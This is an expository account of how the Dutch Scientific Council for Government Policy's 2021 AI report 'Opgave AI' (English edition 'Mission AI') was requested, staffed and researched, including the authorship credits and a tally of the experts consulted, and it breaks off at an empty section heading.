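# How the Dutch report "Mission AI" (Opgave AI) was commissioned, researched and written

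## Why the Dutch cabinet asked for advice on AI

*Opgave AI*, by Prins, Sheikh and colleagues, is an advisory report on artificial intelligence (AI) that the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (Dutch abbreviation WRR) presented to the Dutch government in November 2021. Springer published an adapted English edition, *Mission AI*, by Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers, in 2023. The report's main claim is that AI is a "system technology", the council's own term for a technology that is found everywhere, keeps improving and enables complementary innovation in other fields. Earlier system technologies were the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer. The council derives five tasks from their history for government and society in embedding AI. Demystification means replacing inflated hopes and fears with a realistic picture of what AI can do. Contextualisation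 means making AI work in practice, with the right data, networks and trained people. Engagement means involving the people and organisations that AI affects. Regulation means setting the legal frameworks, and positioning concerns the country's economic and security relations with the rest of the world. The council also recommends a policy infrastructure for AI, beginning with a coordination centre.

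### The council and its requests

The WRR began provisionally in 1972, and an act of 30 June 1976 made it permanent. It is an independent body that advises government and parliament on long-term questions that cut across policy sectors. Its members are professors who work with a staff of researchers.

The council can study a subject on its own initiative or in response to a formal request for advice (*adviesaanvraag*) from the cabinet. The main difference is who frames the problem. When the cabinet requests advice, it sets out the problem and ministers have already said they want an answer, whereas for a study of its own the council has to choose the question and then find readers in the ministries. The council reaches its own conclusions in both cases. This mattered here because the cabinet was asking partly about the government's own use of AI, including by the police, the armed forces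 and the customs service.

A later request, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Adviesaanvraag WRR* (2024), gives an idea of what these requests look like. It is a two-page letter to the council's chair, with one annex, and begins by referring to a debate held in the House of Representatives four months earlier. The AI request also originated in parliament, but nearly four years passed before it reached the council.

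### From a Senate motion to a request

In the Gerkens motion of 23 September 2014, named after the Socialist Party senator Arda Gerkens, the Senate wanted the government to ask the Rathenau Institute whether a committee to advise on the ethics of digitalisation was desirable. The institute studies the effects of technology on society. Its *Doelgericht digitaliseren* (2018) reports that senators suspected society was paying too little attention to the ethics of digitalisation. The institute's research supported this suspicion, finding that privacy, safety, equal treatment and autonomy were under pressure. These are examples of public values, which a society wants to protect collectively.

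The institute published that research in February 2017 as *Opwaarderen* ("Upgrading"). It concluded that an ethics committee alone would not protect public values any better. It saw more use in a government-wide vision, firmer political and administrative coordination, and work on public awareness and skills. A second report, *Mensenrechten in het robottijdperk* ("Human rights in the robot age"), followed in May 2017 and grew out of a study for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. The report argued that ethical and legal systems were often unprepared for the new technologies, and suggested looking into two new rights, one against structural covert surveillance or influence and one to meaningful human contact.

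The cabinet answered both reports in one letter on 9 March 2018, *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*. Ollongren (2018) wrote it as minister of the interior, on behalf of herself and four colleagues. She accepted most of the institute's diagnosis but disagreed with its view of the law. The constitution and the human rights treaties also apply online, she argued, and their open wording leaves room for new cases. She saw little sense in amending them without further research, and thought existing privacy law already covered the proposed right against covert surveillance.

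The research she had in mind included a study by the WRR, which the cabinet would ask that same month for advice on the impact of AI on public values. Ollongren also meant to ask the council about human contact, so that it could work out the principle that robots should improve human relationships and not replace them. When Labour senators asked what "improve" could mean, she gave the example of robots that lift patients out of bed, so that nurses have more time for them (Eerste Kamer, *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2018). The theme seems to have faded after that, since it is missing from the list of concerns that Prins and colleagues take from the request in their introduction.

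The request was due in March but was submitted on 11 June 2018, more than two months late, according to *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Blok, 2021). The interior minister had announced it, but Mona Keijzer, then State Secretary for Economic Affairs and Climate Policy, submitted it for the cabinet. Four days later the cabinet published its national digitalisation strategy, which had economic and social opportunities as one of its two tracks. The change of ministry may help explain why a discussion that had begun in the Senate with ethics reached the council as a question that also covered opportunities.

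### The question and the reasons for it

"Mission AI" quotes from both parts of the cabinet's request. Because almost every sector was using more AI, the cabinet saw a need for research across disciplines into "the impact of AI on public values". The second part, which was closer to a ministry's daily business, asked whether the government needed additional policy instruments "to facilitate the opportunities of AI and to answer the challenges".

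According to the WRR's *Verslag van de Hollands Spoor-bijeenkomst over Artificiële Intelligentie* (2018), the cabinet saw opportunities to use AI to predict crime and health risks, find unwanted content on social media, and prevent pupils from dropping out of school. It was also concerned about discrimination, undesirable steering of citizens' behaviour, and how far anyone can check and correct an AI system. The request also touched on liability and on older problems of digitalisation, such as cybersecurity and the concentration of power in technology companies.

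In a letter to the Senate dated 9 July 2018, Sander Dekker, the minister for legal protection, explained why the cabinet had asked the WRR for advice (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming*, 2018). He wrote that existing studies of AI's impact each covered a single discipline, and some only a single sector. Because the impact has legal, economic, ethical and technical sides, the cabinet wanted a study that spanned disciplines and sectors. It also wanted the result to guide European and international discussions.

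The first reason holds up fairly well. Dekker's own inventory of current projects lists many narrow studies, including a legal one on algorithms and fundamental rights and others on automated decisions, AI in education, and platform work and labour law. But "single discipline" describes the Rathenau reports poorly. In March, Ollongren had credited the institute with being the first to examine new technologies in relation to a broad range of human rights and public values. The two reports covered robots and virtual and augmented reality as well as AI, so a cross-disciplinary study of AI alone was still missing.

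The European reason for requesting advice was weaker because of timing. The European Commission planned to issue ethical guidelines for AI by the end of 2018 and guidance on product liability by mid-2019, so a council that received its question in June 2018 had little chance of influencing either. The Commission then proposed its AI regulation in April 2021, before the report appeared in November. The proposal was not yet law, so Dutch advice could still have some influence, but only as a comment on the Commission's draft.

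In the letter, Dekker also used the request, sent four weeks earlier, to argue against a new investigation. Senator Duthler had tabled a motion in May asking the government to examine whether the digital transformation needed further rules. Dekker listed everything under way, including the WRR study, and advised the Senate against the motion because another investigation would add little. The request could be read as a way for the cabinet to buy time, but the cabinet's other activities count at least partly against that reading.

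### What else the cabinet could have done

The Senate had started with the idea of an ethics committee, which the cabinet did not take up in its response. The Rathenau Institute's finding gave the cabinet a good justification, and the finding is reasonable, since a committee can advise but cannot make ministries work together. In April 2018, however, the Socialist senators complained, in an exchange published by the Eerste Kamer, that the cabinet's plans were so practical that they were almost about implementation, whereas the Gerkens motion had been meant to be more abstract. They cited Stephen Hawking's call to set limits for AI in advance and asked how politicians would prepare for systems that might outgrow human control. They also feared that the next cabinet would let the subject drop. A standing committee would have addressed that last concern better than any single report can.

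They were still dissatisfied in September. In the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een nader schriftelijk overleg* (2018), they noted that the cabinet's strategy had one page on ethics, and they found much talk but little action. Ollongren replied with a list of measures, including a planned two-step increase of seven million euros in the data protection authority's budget.

Alongside its request to the council, the cabinet sought quicker answers from separate studies, including legal ones. The interior ministry commissioned Utrecht University to examine how algorithms affect fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. That study was complete by October 2018, before the council's own had properly begun, and Dekker expected the council to draw on it. The justice ministry's research centre, the WODC, planned a study, looking five to ten years ahead, of algorithms that make decisions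 by themselves. The interior ministry also ordered a first survey of the algorithms that public bodies were using, and the education ministry ordered a study of AI in schools that the council could use as a case. Such studies can answer a ministry's existing questions within months, but they are less suited to identifying questions it has missed. For that, the cabinet needed someone with a wider brief and more time.

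The cabinet also set up its interdepartmental working group, or at least promised to. Ollongren announced in March 2018 that the group, led by the interior ministry, would develop a government view on digitalisation, public values and human rights. By July, the group was due to start in the autumn and focus on AI and ethics. A working group of officials is close to the decisions and can act on what it learns, but it is not independent of the ministers it serves. The Socialist senators' complaint about practicality was specifically about this group.

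The request did not displace the government's own work on AI. On 8 October 2019, the *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2019) set out risks, opportunities and policy measures for AI, public values and human rights, and the cabinet released its strategic action plan for AI at the same time. The council's advice came two years later. This timing is the strongest evidence that the cabinet did not use the council to put off action. It also meant the council would be advising a government that already had an AI policy.

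### Why the council said yes

The WRR responded positively, explaining that the subject was closely related to four of its earlier publications: *Staat zonder land* ("State without land", 1998), *iOverheid* ("iGovernment", 2011), *De robot de baas* ("Mastering the robot", 2015) and *Big Data in een vrije en veilige samenleving* ("Big data in a free and secure society", 2016).

In a two-page note for parliament that September, *De Nederlandse Digitaliseringsstrategie*, council staff member Passchier (2018) used all four publications to criticise the cabinet's new digitalisation strategy. In 1998 the council had warned that digitalisation can undermine the principle of legality, the rule that government may act only on the basis of law, because change is fast and networks ignore borders. In 2011 it warned that if policymakers wait too long to influence a digital technology, earlier choices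 become harder to change and steering becomes very expensive. In its 2015 study of work, the council doubted that training more people in technical skills was enough. It thought it more useful to ask which tasks only people can do and which ones society wants people to keep. In 2016 it argued that the greatest risks and opportunities of big data lay in the analysis and use of data, whereas lawmakers had tended to look at collection and sharing.

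This was a sound reason to accept, because the council could build on two decades of its own thinking about law and work as well as technology. The drawback was that a body with settled views on digitalisation may see them confirmed in the next technology. Prins and colleagues do repeat the 2011 warning, arguing that if a government waits too long to act on AI, a few companies may become so powerful that the situation is hard to reverse.

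Passchier wrote the note, dated 7 September 2018, for a round table of the House's economic affairs committee six days later. It has only a short paragraph on the AI study, which the council was still preparing. Passchier wrote that the council expected AI to become an important part of future digitalisation strategies because it makes many of the questions raised by digitalisation even more urgent. Passchier did not predict what the study would find. The cabinet had left fundamental rights and ethics to the last chapter of its strategy, but Passchier wanted them to come first, while politicians could still influence the technology without too great a sacrifice. On 2 October the council held a kick-off meeting for the study, and the prime minister attended the first part.

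## Who wrote the report

Haroon Sheikh, who coordinated the AI study with Erik Schrijvers, joined the council's staff on 1 October 2018, according to his VU Amsterdam profile, *prof. dr. Haroon Sheikh*. The kick-off meeting was the next day. Schrijvers had been on the staff since 2003. Corien Prins, chair of the council, was the member with primary responsibility for the report. The cover of the English edition names all three as authors. The Dutch report has six writers and is formally the advice of the whole council.

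### Six names in Dutch, three in English

The credits page of the Dutch report, *Opgave AI*, presents it as advice to the government in the name of the full council, then lists the six people who prepared and wrote it. They are listed by role, with Prins first, then the two coordinators, then the staff members Eline de Jong and Monique Steijns, and finally Mark Bovens, the second council member in the group. The council's web page for the project, WRR's *Project team Artificial Intelligence*, lists Bovens as the substitute chair.

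Sheikh and colleagues divide the credit differently in the English edition. Sheikh's name comes first on the cover, although the preface still puts Prins first. The preface now credits De Jong, Steijns and Bovens with "support" rather than writing, and adds an intern, Tessel van Oirsouw, to the support group.

| Person | Dutch report (2021) | English edition (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Corien Prins | Writer; council chair and lead member | Author, second on the cover |
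| Haroon Sheikh | Writer; project coordinator | Author, first on the cover |
| Erik Schrijvers | Writer; project coordinator | Author, third on the cover |
| Eline de Jong | Writer; staff member | Support; no longer on the staff |
| Monique Steijns | Writer; staff member | Support |
| Mark Bovens | Writer; council member | Support |
| Tessel van Oirsouw | Intern | Support; intern |
| Reijer Passchier | Former staff member, in the group for a time | No credit in the preface |

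The preface gives no reason for the change, but the council had done something similar with its Report 101. The Dutch edition, *Voorbereiden op digitale ontwrichting*, uses the same formula about the full council and lists four writers: Prins, Schrijvers, Passchier and Marianne de Visser. The English edition, *Preparing for Digital Disruption* (2021), lists Schrijvers, the project coordinator, first, followed by Prins and Passchier, and omits De Visser, the second council member.

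Sheikh's position on the cover of *Mission AI* and Bovens's absence from it fit that pattern, though two books are limited evidence for one. The pattern does not explain what happened to De Jong and Steijns, because Passchier, also a staff member, kept his authorship in the earlier book. They may have written less of the AI report, but neither version's credits show who drafted which chapter.

The council asks to be cited as the author of the Dutch report: Wetenschappelijke Raad voor het Regeringsbeleid (2021), *Opgave AI. De nieuwe systeemtechnologie*, WRR-Rapport 105, The Hague. The English book is cited under its three authors: Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers (2023), *Mission AI: The New System Technology*, Springer. The Dutch report is the one to cite for the council's advice to the Dutch government, since the English book is an adaptation. The three authors adapted the text for foreign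 readers without updating it, so its account of the state of AI dates from 2021, despite the 2023 publication date.

### Advice from the whole council

The King appoints the council's members. There were eight in November 2021, and only Prins and Bovens belonged to the AI group, so the other six, all professors, took responsibility for a text they had not written. Prins and the council's secretary, Frans Brom, signed the letter of 5 November 2021 that presented the report to the prime minister, Mark Rutte. By contrast, the council's working papers are the responsibility of their own authors.

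The council could have published the AI study that way too, as the work of six named researchers, but it would have lost some standing with the cabinet. Prins and Brom end their letter by asking for the cabinet's findings under the act that established the council, which a group of individual scholars could not do. Collective advice also survives changes of staff, which matters because governments will deal with AI for decades. De Jong had left by the time the English edition appeared, and Schrijvers has left since.

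The drawback is that readers cannot see where the members disagreed or how much the other six shaped the text. When individuals sign a study, it is easier to hold someone responsible for a claim that turns out wrong. The credits page partly addresses this by naming the writers as well as the council, which seems a sensible compromise for advice to a government.

Prins's double role is harder to defend, because she led the writing and also chaired the body that had to adopt the result. She later co-wrote the English edition and was an editor, with Brom, of the Springer series in which it appeared. Having the chair lead a project gives it more influence in The Hague, but colleagues may find it harder to send back her draft than someone else's. Bovens's place in the group and the outside reviewers gave some protection against this.

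The introduction opens with lines from an article that *The Guardian* published in September 2020 as the work of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. Prins and colleagues then say that humans wrote their own report entirely, and that they expect advice of this kind to remain human work. They add that people turned out to have contributed heavily to the newspaper article as well. There is little reason to doubt that humans wrote the report, since a language model in 2021 would have been of little help with some 500 pages that six people had to defend before a cabinet. The forecast about future advice was bolder, and it is still in the English edition, which came out after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

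### The three named authors

Prins is a lawyer who has worked on the regulation of digital technology since the 1990s. She is a professor of law and information technology at Tilburg University, where she set up a research centre on law, technology and society in 1995. According to the WRR's *Appointment of new chairman of Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy* (2016), she was a council member from 2008 to 2013 and was dean of Tilburg's law school when the cabinet chose her to chair the council. She started on 1 April 2017, fourteen months before the AI request arrived.

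During her first term, in 2011, the council published *iOverheid*, one of the four publications it gave as its reason for accepting the request for the AI report. In her own research on AI, she studies its use by courts and what that means for the independence and impartiality of judges. According to Rijksoverheid's *Benoeming nieuwe voorzitter WRR* (2026), a government notice of 30 October, she will leave the council in January 2027 after ten years as chair. Dirk Schoenmaker, a professor of finance at Erasmus University Rotterdam, will succeed her on 1 February.

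According to his WRR profile, Sheikh studied public administration, political science and philosophy at Leiden and Oxford, and earned a doctorate in philosophy on how ancient traditions influence modern societies. He then researched emerging markets for the investment firms Cyrte and Dasym. From 2015 to 2018 he ran Freedomlab, a think tank on technology and shifts in global power, which later wrote a working paper for the AI study. He thus came from outside both government and technology law. His books include *The Rise of the East*, about Eurasia and the world order, and *Embedding Technopolis*. The council also uses the word "embedding" for what society must do with AI.

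He is still at the council and is also professor by special appointment of strategic governance of global technologies at VU Amsterdam. Since January 2024 he has advised the International Scientific Report on AI Safety and a Council of Europe committee on AI. His later work for the council has focused more on geopolitics. He co-wrote its 2024 report on the Netherlands in a fragmenting world order, which he discussed in *Quality infrastructure in a fragmenting world order*, an interview for the Dutch accreditation body RvA. He described the council's job there in modest terms, saying that it provides a framework for thinking, that the government adopts some recommendations and not others, and that some ideas catch on only when circumstances change.

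Schrijvers had the longest experience of how the council worked. He studied at a conservatory and an art academy before he turned to history and philosophy, according to the WRR's *dr. E.K. (Erik) Schrijvers*. In 2012 he completed a doctorate at Utrecht University on the history of political representation outside parliament. At the council he had coordinated a 2006 report on how government learns, and later contributed to publications on big data and on the public core of the internet, the parts that everyone depends on.

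In 2016 and 2017 he was on loan to the interior ministry as scientific secretary of a study group on the information society and government. The interior minister announced the AI request in March 2018. The project therefore had a coordinator who knew how officials deal with digital questions, but who had also recently worked for a ministry that the report would advise. He had returned to the council about a year before the request came. *Erik Schrijvers*, an undated profile from DEN, the Dutch knowledge institute for culture and digital transformation, lists his current post as lecturer in crisis management at the Dutch Institute for Public Safety. He also sits on DEN's supervisory board.

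These careers match the report's five tasks fairly well. Prins's field is regulation, Sheikh's is the country's position in the world, and Schrijvers knew well the history from which the council derived all five. Steijns studied law at the University of Amsterdam and specialised in information law. The WRR's *J.M. (Monique) Steijns* mentions her commitment to human rights and her working paper on civil society organisations, the subject of the engagement task. The team may have seen these five tasks in the historical material partly because its members already worked on such questions. That would not make the tasks wrong, but a group of economists and engineers might have produced a different list.

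### People who came and went

Besides the six writers, twelve people belonged to the project group for part of the time. The most senior was Passchier, the constitutional lawyer who had written the council's note for parliament in September 2018. Prins and colleagues write that he was in the group during 2019 and part of 2020. According to a publisher's biography at Schweitzer Online, he worked at the council until June 2020 and was then an assistant professor at the Open University and at Leiden University.

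He therefore left some seventeen months before the report appeared, and Prins and colleagues mention him in the preface as a former staff member, not as one of the writers. This is defensible, since he could not answer for chapters that others later revised, but it makes his contribution hard to judge. He may have worked on the project for well over a year, while the group was settling its approach.

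Passchier published a book on AI and the constitutional state in 2021. Its subject and date make a connection with his work at the council plausible, but the overlap in subject is weak evidence, because a constitutional lawyer interested in AI could have written it anyway. The book is also not one of the five working papers that the council lists as preparation for the report.

The other eleven were Ivo Knottnerus, a trainee from the national government's programme; nine interns; and Riccardo Rapparini, whose role the preface does not specify. Steijns plays a key part in supervising the council's interns. The project's web page lists several of the interns as members alongside Steijns and De Jong, without marking them as interns. Van Oirsouw's promotion to the English edition's credits suggests that she helped with that edition, or was at least there late in the project.

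Two experienced staff members, Robert Went and Huub Dijstelbloem, acted as sounding boards at the start without joining the group. Dijstelbloem is also professor of philosophy of science and politics at the University of Amsterdam, according to a biography at the bookseller Akademibokhandeln, and studies topics such as border control technology. Consulting colleagues is quick and inexpensive, but because both men worked for the council, they were better able to test the plan against the council's experience than to question its usual way of working.

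### A team without an AI researcher

The writers' Dutch academic titles give a rough idea of their training. Prins, Steijns and Bovens use *mr.*, the title of a law graduate. Sheikh and Schrijvers have doctorates in or close to philosophy. De Jong uses *drs.*, an older title for graduates in many subjects, so her discipline can't be inferred from it. None of the six uses *ir.*, the title of a graduate engineer. The only science degree in the credits is Van Oirsouw's BSc, which Dutch universities also award in social sciences.

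The cabinet's question explains much of this, since people trained in law, philosophy and the study of government are the obvious ones to answer it. In VU Magazine's *The West will have to run just to keep up with countries*, Sheikh calls himself a philosopher with a penchant for multidisciplinary work, which is useful in a coordinator when the material comes from many fields. The group got technical knowledge from outsiders through interviews, commissioned papers and a review of the draft. This had the advantage that no single AI researcher's view of the field could dominate the report.

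The lack of an AI researcher in the group matters more where the report itself makes technical judgements. The clearest case is demystification, which requires deciding which hopes and fears about AI are inflated. In their summary, Prins and colleagues count the idea that AI could equal and even surpass all human abilities as one of the extreme images of AI, but AI researchers disagree about whether it could. The group could read and interview both sides, but then had to choose between experts whose technical arguments it could not easily check. An outside reader who sees the text in the last phase can correct mistakes, but has less chance to change the chapter's starting point.

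The council did have a member with a technical background, Suzanne Hulscher. The University of Twente's *Suzanne Hulscher becomes member of The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy* quotes the council's expectation, when she joined, that she would introduce "the technical and scientific disciplines". As a council member in 2021, she shared responsibility for the AI report, but she was not in the project group. Her field is water management, so she could have told the others how engineers bring a technology into use, but probably less about machine learning, for which the council would have needed a computer scientist among the writers.

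## How the evidence was gathered

Outside sources were more important to the group because none of the writers was an AI researcher. Prins and colleagues describe their method in one sentence of the foreword. They studied scientific literature and policy documents, held interviews and discussion meetings, and added their own analysis. Reading probably took most of the time, since the Dutch report has more than 920 footnotes and a bibliography of about forty pages.

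The interior ministry had already ordered a survey of the public bodies that use AI, and the group did not run its own. According to WRR's *Artificial Intelligence*, the cabinet had also asked for an overarching study to supplement existing ones, and such a study depends mainly on other people's research. Some of this research came from the government itself. Prins and colleagues cite a legal study of automated decisions that Kulk and Van Deursen wrote for the justice ministry's research centre, and they spoke to Van Deursen.

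### The kick-off meeting

The council organised the meeting of 2 October 2018 together with the Strategieberaad Rijksbreed, a strategy forum for the whole of central government. According to the WRR, more than seventy people took part, from ministries, companies, universities, research institutes, advisory councils and planning agencies. The prime minister stayed for the first part. Prins gave a short introduction, three talks followed, and Brom then led a discussion.

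Maarten de Rijke, a professor of AI at the University of Amsterdam, spoke about what AI is and what it can do. He thought confusion about this sometimes kept people from discussing the questions that mattered most to society. He defined AI as a system that can perceive, act and adapt with some autonomy. Systems can learn from data by imitating a supervisor's examples, looking for structure in the data, or responding to rewards. De Rijke considered systems that learn this way useful for decisions under uncertainty where there is plenty of historical data, such as judging the prognosis of lung cancer or the prospects of a start-up. But he expected better decisions in practice only if people and machines learned to work together closely, which he called hybrid intelligence.

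Catelijne Muller, a member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, discussed AI's effects on society. As an example of harm, she cited an American system for predicting reoffending that turned out to be biased against black defendants. On employment, she thought it more important to ask how AI enters the workplace than how many jobs would disappear, because predictions of job losses varied so widely that they mainly showed how little anyone knew. She also opposed giving AI systems legal personality, arguing that existing liability law could deal with them and that legal personality would weaken the law's preventive effect.

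Bennie Mols, a science journalist, compared national AI strategies at a time when the Netherlands did not have one. The countries all wanted to maximise the returns from AI and minimise its costs and risks, but in different ways. China wanted to lead the world in AI innovation by 2030 through close cooperation between government and industry, whereas the United States gave the market more room. Mols saw an opportunity for European countries to find a middle way together. He wanted people without a technical background to help develop AI, and he wanted democratic control over its goals because people have to decide what a machine should optimise.

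Several points from the meeting reappear in the report. De Rijke's complaint about confusion is close to the report's argument for demystifying AI, and participants likewise wanted the media to give citizens a balanced picture of it. They thought training was needed both because people would have to learn to work with AI and because later generations, who had never worked without it, might be unable to judge it. "Mission AI" recommends a system of training and certification for those who use AI or are responsible for its use. Its definition of AI comes from Muller's expert group and, like De Rijke's, requires only some degree of autonomy. This overlap is weak evidence of the meeting's influence, because many of these ideas were already common in 2018.

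The report is more optimistic about CERN as a model for AI research than the discussion was. Researchers had proposed CLAIRE, a large European AI institute that people at the meeting compared to CERN, the physics laboratory. According to the council's account, it was uncertain whether this would work, because CERN's fundamental research has no economic significance apart from its spin-offs, whereas people have enormous economic expectations of AI. Prins and colleagues use CERN as an encouraging example. They write that pooled research put Europe at the forefront of particle physics, and that stronger AI networks in the Netherlands could produce spin-offs for Dutch companies. They advise studying the conditions under which such collaborations succeed, but that passage does not answer the objection about economic expectations.

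### Five working papers

The council commissioned five working papers for the report and put them on its website. Mols wrote *Internationaal AI-beleid* ("International AI policy"). It has the same subtitle as his talk, "Dumb data, smart computers and wise people", so he probably based the paper on the talk. Its subject was useful to the group at the start, when the Netherlands could still learn from other countries' strategies before adopting its own in October 2019. In the report's introduction, Prins and colleagues mention dozens of national strategies as a sign that governments have become interested in AI. But the bibliography has no entry under Mols, so readers cannot see what the group took from him.

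Sjoerd Bakker and Pim Korsten of the think tank Freedomlab wrote a paper on AI as a general purpose technology, the research literature's term for a technology usable across the whole economy. According to its subtitle, the paper takes a historical perspective on strategic interests and responsible use. Of the papers, this one is closest in subject to the report's main argument, which compares AI with earlier system technologies. The council may have taken this approach partly from the paper, or it may have commissioned the paper because it already favoured the approach.

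Sheikh had headed Freedomlab until 2018, according to his WRR profile. Asking his former colleagues for a paper was a poor way to test the historical approach, because people who had recently worked with him were more likely to share his assumptions, though it was not improper and he knew what they could do. An economic historian with no connection to the group might have been more sceptical about comparing AI with electricity. The group did speak to Johan Schot of Utrecht University, whose work on the history of European technology appears in the bibliography, so Freedomlab was not its only source on the subject.

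Readers would have struggled to notice the connection. The foreword of the Dutch report names Freedomlab next to the two authors but does not mention that Sheikh had worked there, though one sentence would have been enough to do so. Sheikh's biography in the English edition includes his time at Freedomlab, but the preface leaves out the working papers.

Five researchers at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, described the technological ecosystem of AI in the Netherlands, meaning everything the technology needs around it to work. The chapter on contextualisation starts with the same subject. AI needs telecommunications networks, chips, supercomputers and good data, and it becomes connected with other new technologies such as 5G and quantum computing. The council recommends that the country choose the fields in which it wants to develop AI, then investigate where the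 technical environment in those fields needs to change. TNO's paper gave the group some of the technical expertise it lacked, although a study of what AI needs helps less in judging how capable AI could become.

Ernst Hirsch Ballin, a lawyer and former justice minister, wrote *Mensenrechten als ijkpunten van artificiële intelligentie* (2021). It is the only one of the five papers listed with the English book on the council's web page, WRR's *Artificial Intelligence is the new system technology* (2023), where it appears under the title "Human rights as benchmarks of artificial intelligence". In the report's introduction, Prins and colleagues argue that reducing AI's impact to a fixed list of public values is risky, and they refer to Hirsch Ballin in a footnote. According to their summary, he shows how AI can help to realise human rights, rather than going through them one by one to judge whether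 AI practices are acceptable.

This supports their view that AI can strengthen public values as well as threaten them. But courts need to test particular practices against particular rights. A Dutch court stopped the government's fraud-detection system SyRI in 2020 because the law behind it violated the right to respect for private life. Hirsch Ballin's approach is more useful for deciding what governments should try to achieve with AI than for deciding when they have gone too far.

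Monique Steijns, a member of the project group, wrote a paper on how civil society organisations can act as a countervailing power, or a check on the companies and public bodies that use AI. The report's chapter on engagement covers resistance, monitoring and cooperation, and the council recommends that the government use subsidies, training and partnerships to help these organisations extend their work to AI. Having a staff member write the paper made sense because she could use what she learned directly in the report. But the paper and the report were therefore not independent, so agreement between them adds little support for the report's conclusions.

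### Interviews and visits

Prins and colleagues report interviewing or talking with more than 170 outside experts, in the Netherlands and abroad. The group also made several working visits, including to NATO, the French government and France Stratégie, which advises that government on long-term policy. It was in repeated contact with members of both houses of parliament and with the interdepartmental working group on AI, and met with the chairs of the other advisory councils.

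These contacts helped the council write advice the government could use, but they also brought the council close to the people whose policy it was assessing. The list of people consulted includes Mona Keijzer, who had submitted the request on the cabinet's behalf and later presented the government's AI action plan. The interior ministry, which was to lead the interdepartmental working group, has more names on the list than any other organisation.

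The visits are harder to trace. The list includes eight people from French public bodies, among them three ministries and the data protection authority. It names nobody from NATO and only one person from the Dutch defence ministry, although national security takes up about half of the chapter on positioning. The group may have spoken to people at NATO who did not want to be named. The English preface mentions the interviews but not the visits or the contacts with parliament.

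### Counting the people consulted

The printed list gives 176 names, each with the person's organisation at the time of the conversation. The table counts each person once, under the first organisation listed. Emile Aarts, for example, is listed with both Tilburg University and the Dutch AI Coalition, and counts as a university researcher. The table has separate rows for ministries, for regulators and inspectorates, for independent watchdogs such as the Court of Audit, and for all other national public bodies, including state-funded research institutes.

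| Type of organisation | People | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch ministries | 44 | Interior (10), infrastructure (7), justice (5) |
| Universities | 28 | University of Amsterdam (8), Utrecht University (5) |
| Companies, including law, consulting and research firms | 23 | Microsoft (3), IBM (2), TomTom (2) |
| Other Dutch national public bodies | 19 | Tax administration (3), customs (2), Rathenau Institute (2) |
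| Dutch regulators and inspectorates | 18 | Data protection authority (4), Radiocommunications Agency (4) |
| Independent Dutch watchdogs and high councils of state | 10 | Court of Audit (3), Institute for Human Rights (3) |
| Business associations, coalitions and shared sector bodies | 10 | Dutch AI Coalition (2), SURF (2) |
| French public bodies | 8 | France Stratégie (2), Academy of Technologies (2) |
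| Civil society groups and think tanks | 8 | Privacy First (2), AI Now Institute (2) |
| Dutch parliament, parties and local government | 6 | Association of Netherlands Municipalities (2) |
| Other | 2 | Bennie Mols, The Fluid Society |
| Total | 176 | |

Some of the choices are debatable, since the vehicle authority RDW, for instance, could count as a regulator instead of as another public body. Moving a few names would not change the main result, which is that 97 of the 176 people, or 55 per cent, worked in the Dutch public sector. Ministries and regulators alone account for 62, more than a third. Of the 43 Dutch AI applications in the report's appendix, 18 are under central government, municipalities and the police.

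It made sense to interview officials because the cabinet had asked whether the government needed additional policy instruments, and officials know which ones exist and where they fall short. The group spoke to people from eleven ministries, which suits a technology that affects almost every policy area. The officials do not seem to have dissuaded the council from criticism, since Prins and colleagues write that they do not consider the current arrangements for AI policy adequate.

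### Who is missing from the list

Prins and colleagues write that organisations for employees, patients, teachers, people in poverty and groups facing discrimination know too little about AI, and that their voice is missing from many discussions of it. The list has a similar gap. It includes the employers' federation VNO-NCW but no trade union, patients' association or teachers' organisation, and its civil society groups mostly specialise in technology or privacy. Steijns's paper may have made up for some of this, and the Institute for Human Rights could speak about discrimination. Still, a few interviews with unions and patients' groups would have been an obvious way to find out what help they needed.

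Nobody on the list worked for the European Commission, which proposed its AI regulation while the group was working. The group could read the proposal, and Muller knew the Commission's thinking from the expert group. But the group might have learned from an interview which parts were still open to change, which would have helped the council advise the Dutch government, one of those that had to negotiate the law.

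The list is much stronger on machine learning, and includes Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam, Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington, Tim Salimans of Google Brain and De Rijke. With their help, the group could check how current systems worked and what they could do.

None of the organisations on the list worked mainly on risks from advanced AI. The group could have approached the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which had both studied the subject for years. Muller had included superintelligence among the areas of impact in her talk on the first day. Prins and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that many fears of malevolent AI taking over the world are not realistic.

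The bibliography does cover the subject, with works by Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, who predicted machines more intelligent than people, and by sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell. The introduction also cites Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the control of AI, though for a count of ethical guidelines. Russell warns in that book that a capable system could do great harm without malevolence, by pursuing the wrong objective. A specialist could have explained this distinction in one conversation. Leaving this perspective out was a mistake for a group that spoke to 176 people, especially since demystification was one of its five tasks.

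### What readers can check

Some people helped with the report in more than one way. Mols spoke at the kick-off, wrote a working paper and is on the list of persons consulted. De Rijke and Muller are also on the list. The group also consulted José van Dijck of Utrecht University, who later reviewed parts of the draft. Overlap is hard to avoid in a small country with few AI experts, but it means that adding up the names on the separate lists somewhat overstates the number of independent sources.

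The council published the names of the people it consulted, the working papers and an account of the kick-off. Readers can therefore see whom the group spoke to and look for gaps, as the table does. However, no interview guide, transcripts or summaries of what those people said seem to be public, and the list does not give the date, length or subject of any conversation.

This makes it difficult to judge how the interviews affected particular recommendations. Prins and colleagues, for example, consider it too early for a separate AI regulator and prefer a coordination centre where ministries, regulators and executive agencies can learn from each other. The group had spoken to 18 people at existing regulators and inspectorates, which might have lost some of their work to a new regulator. The advice can be defended without their input, but readers cannot tell whether they raised the subject.

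Officials may speak more freely when nobody will publish their words, which is a fair reason to keep transcripts private. That reason does not apply to the questions. The council could have added a page or two explaining what topics it raised, when it held the interviews and how it chose the interviewees, without attributing remarks to anyone.

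## From the cabinet's question to the published report

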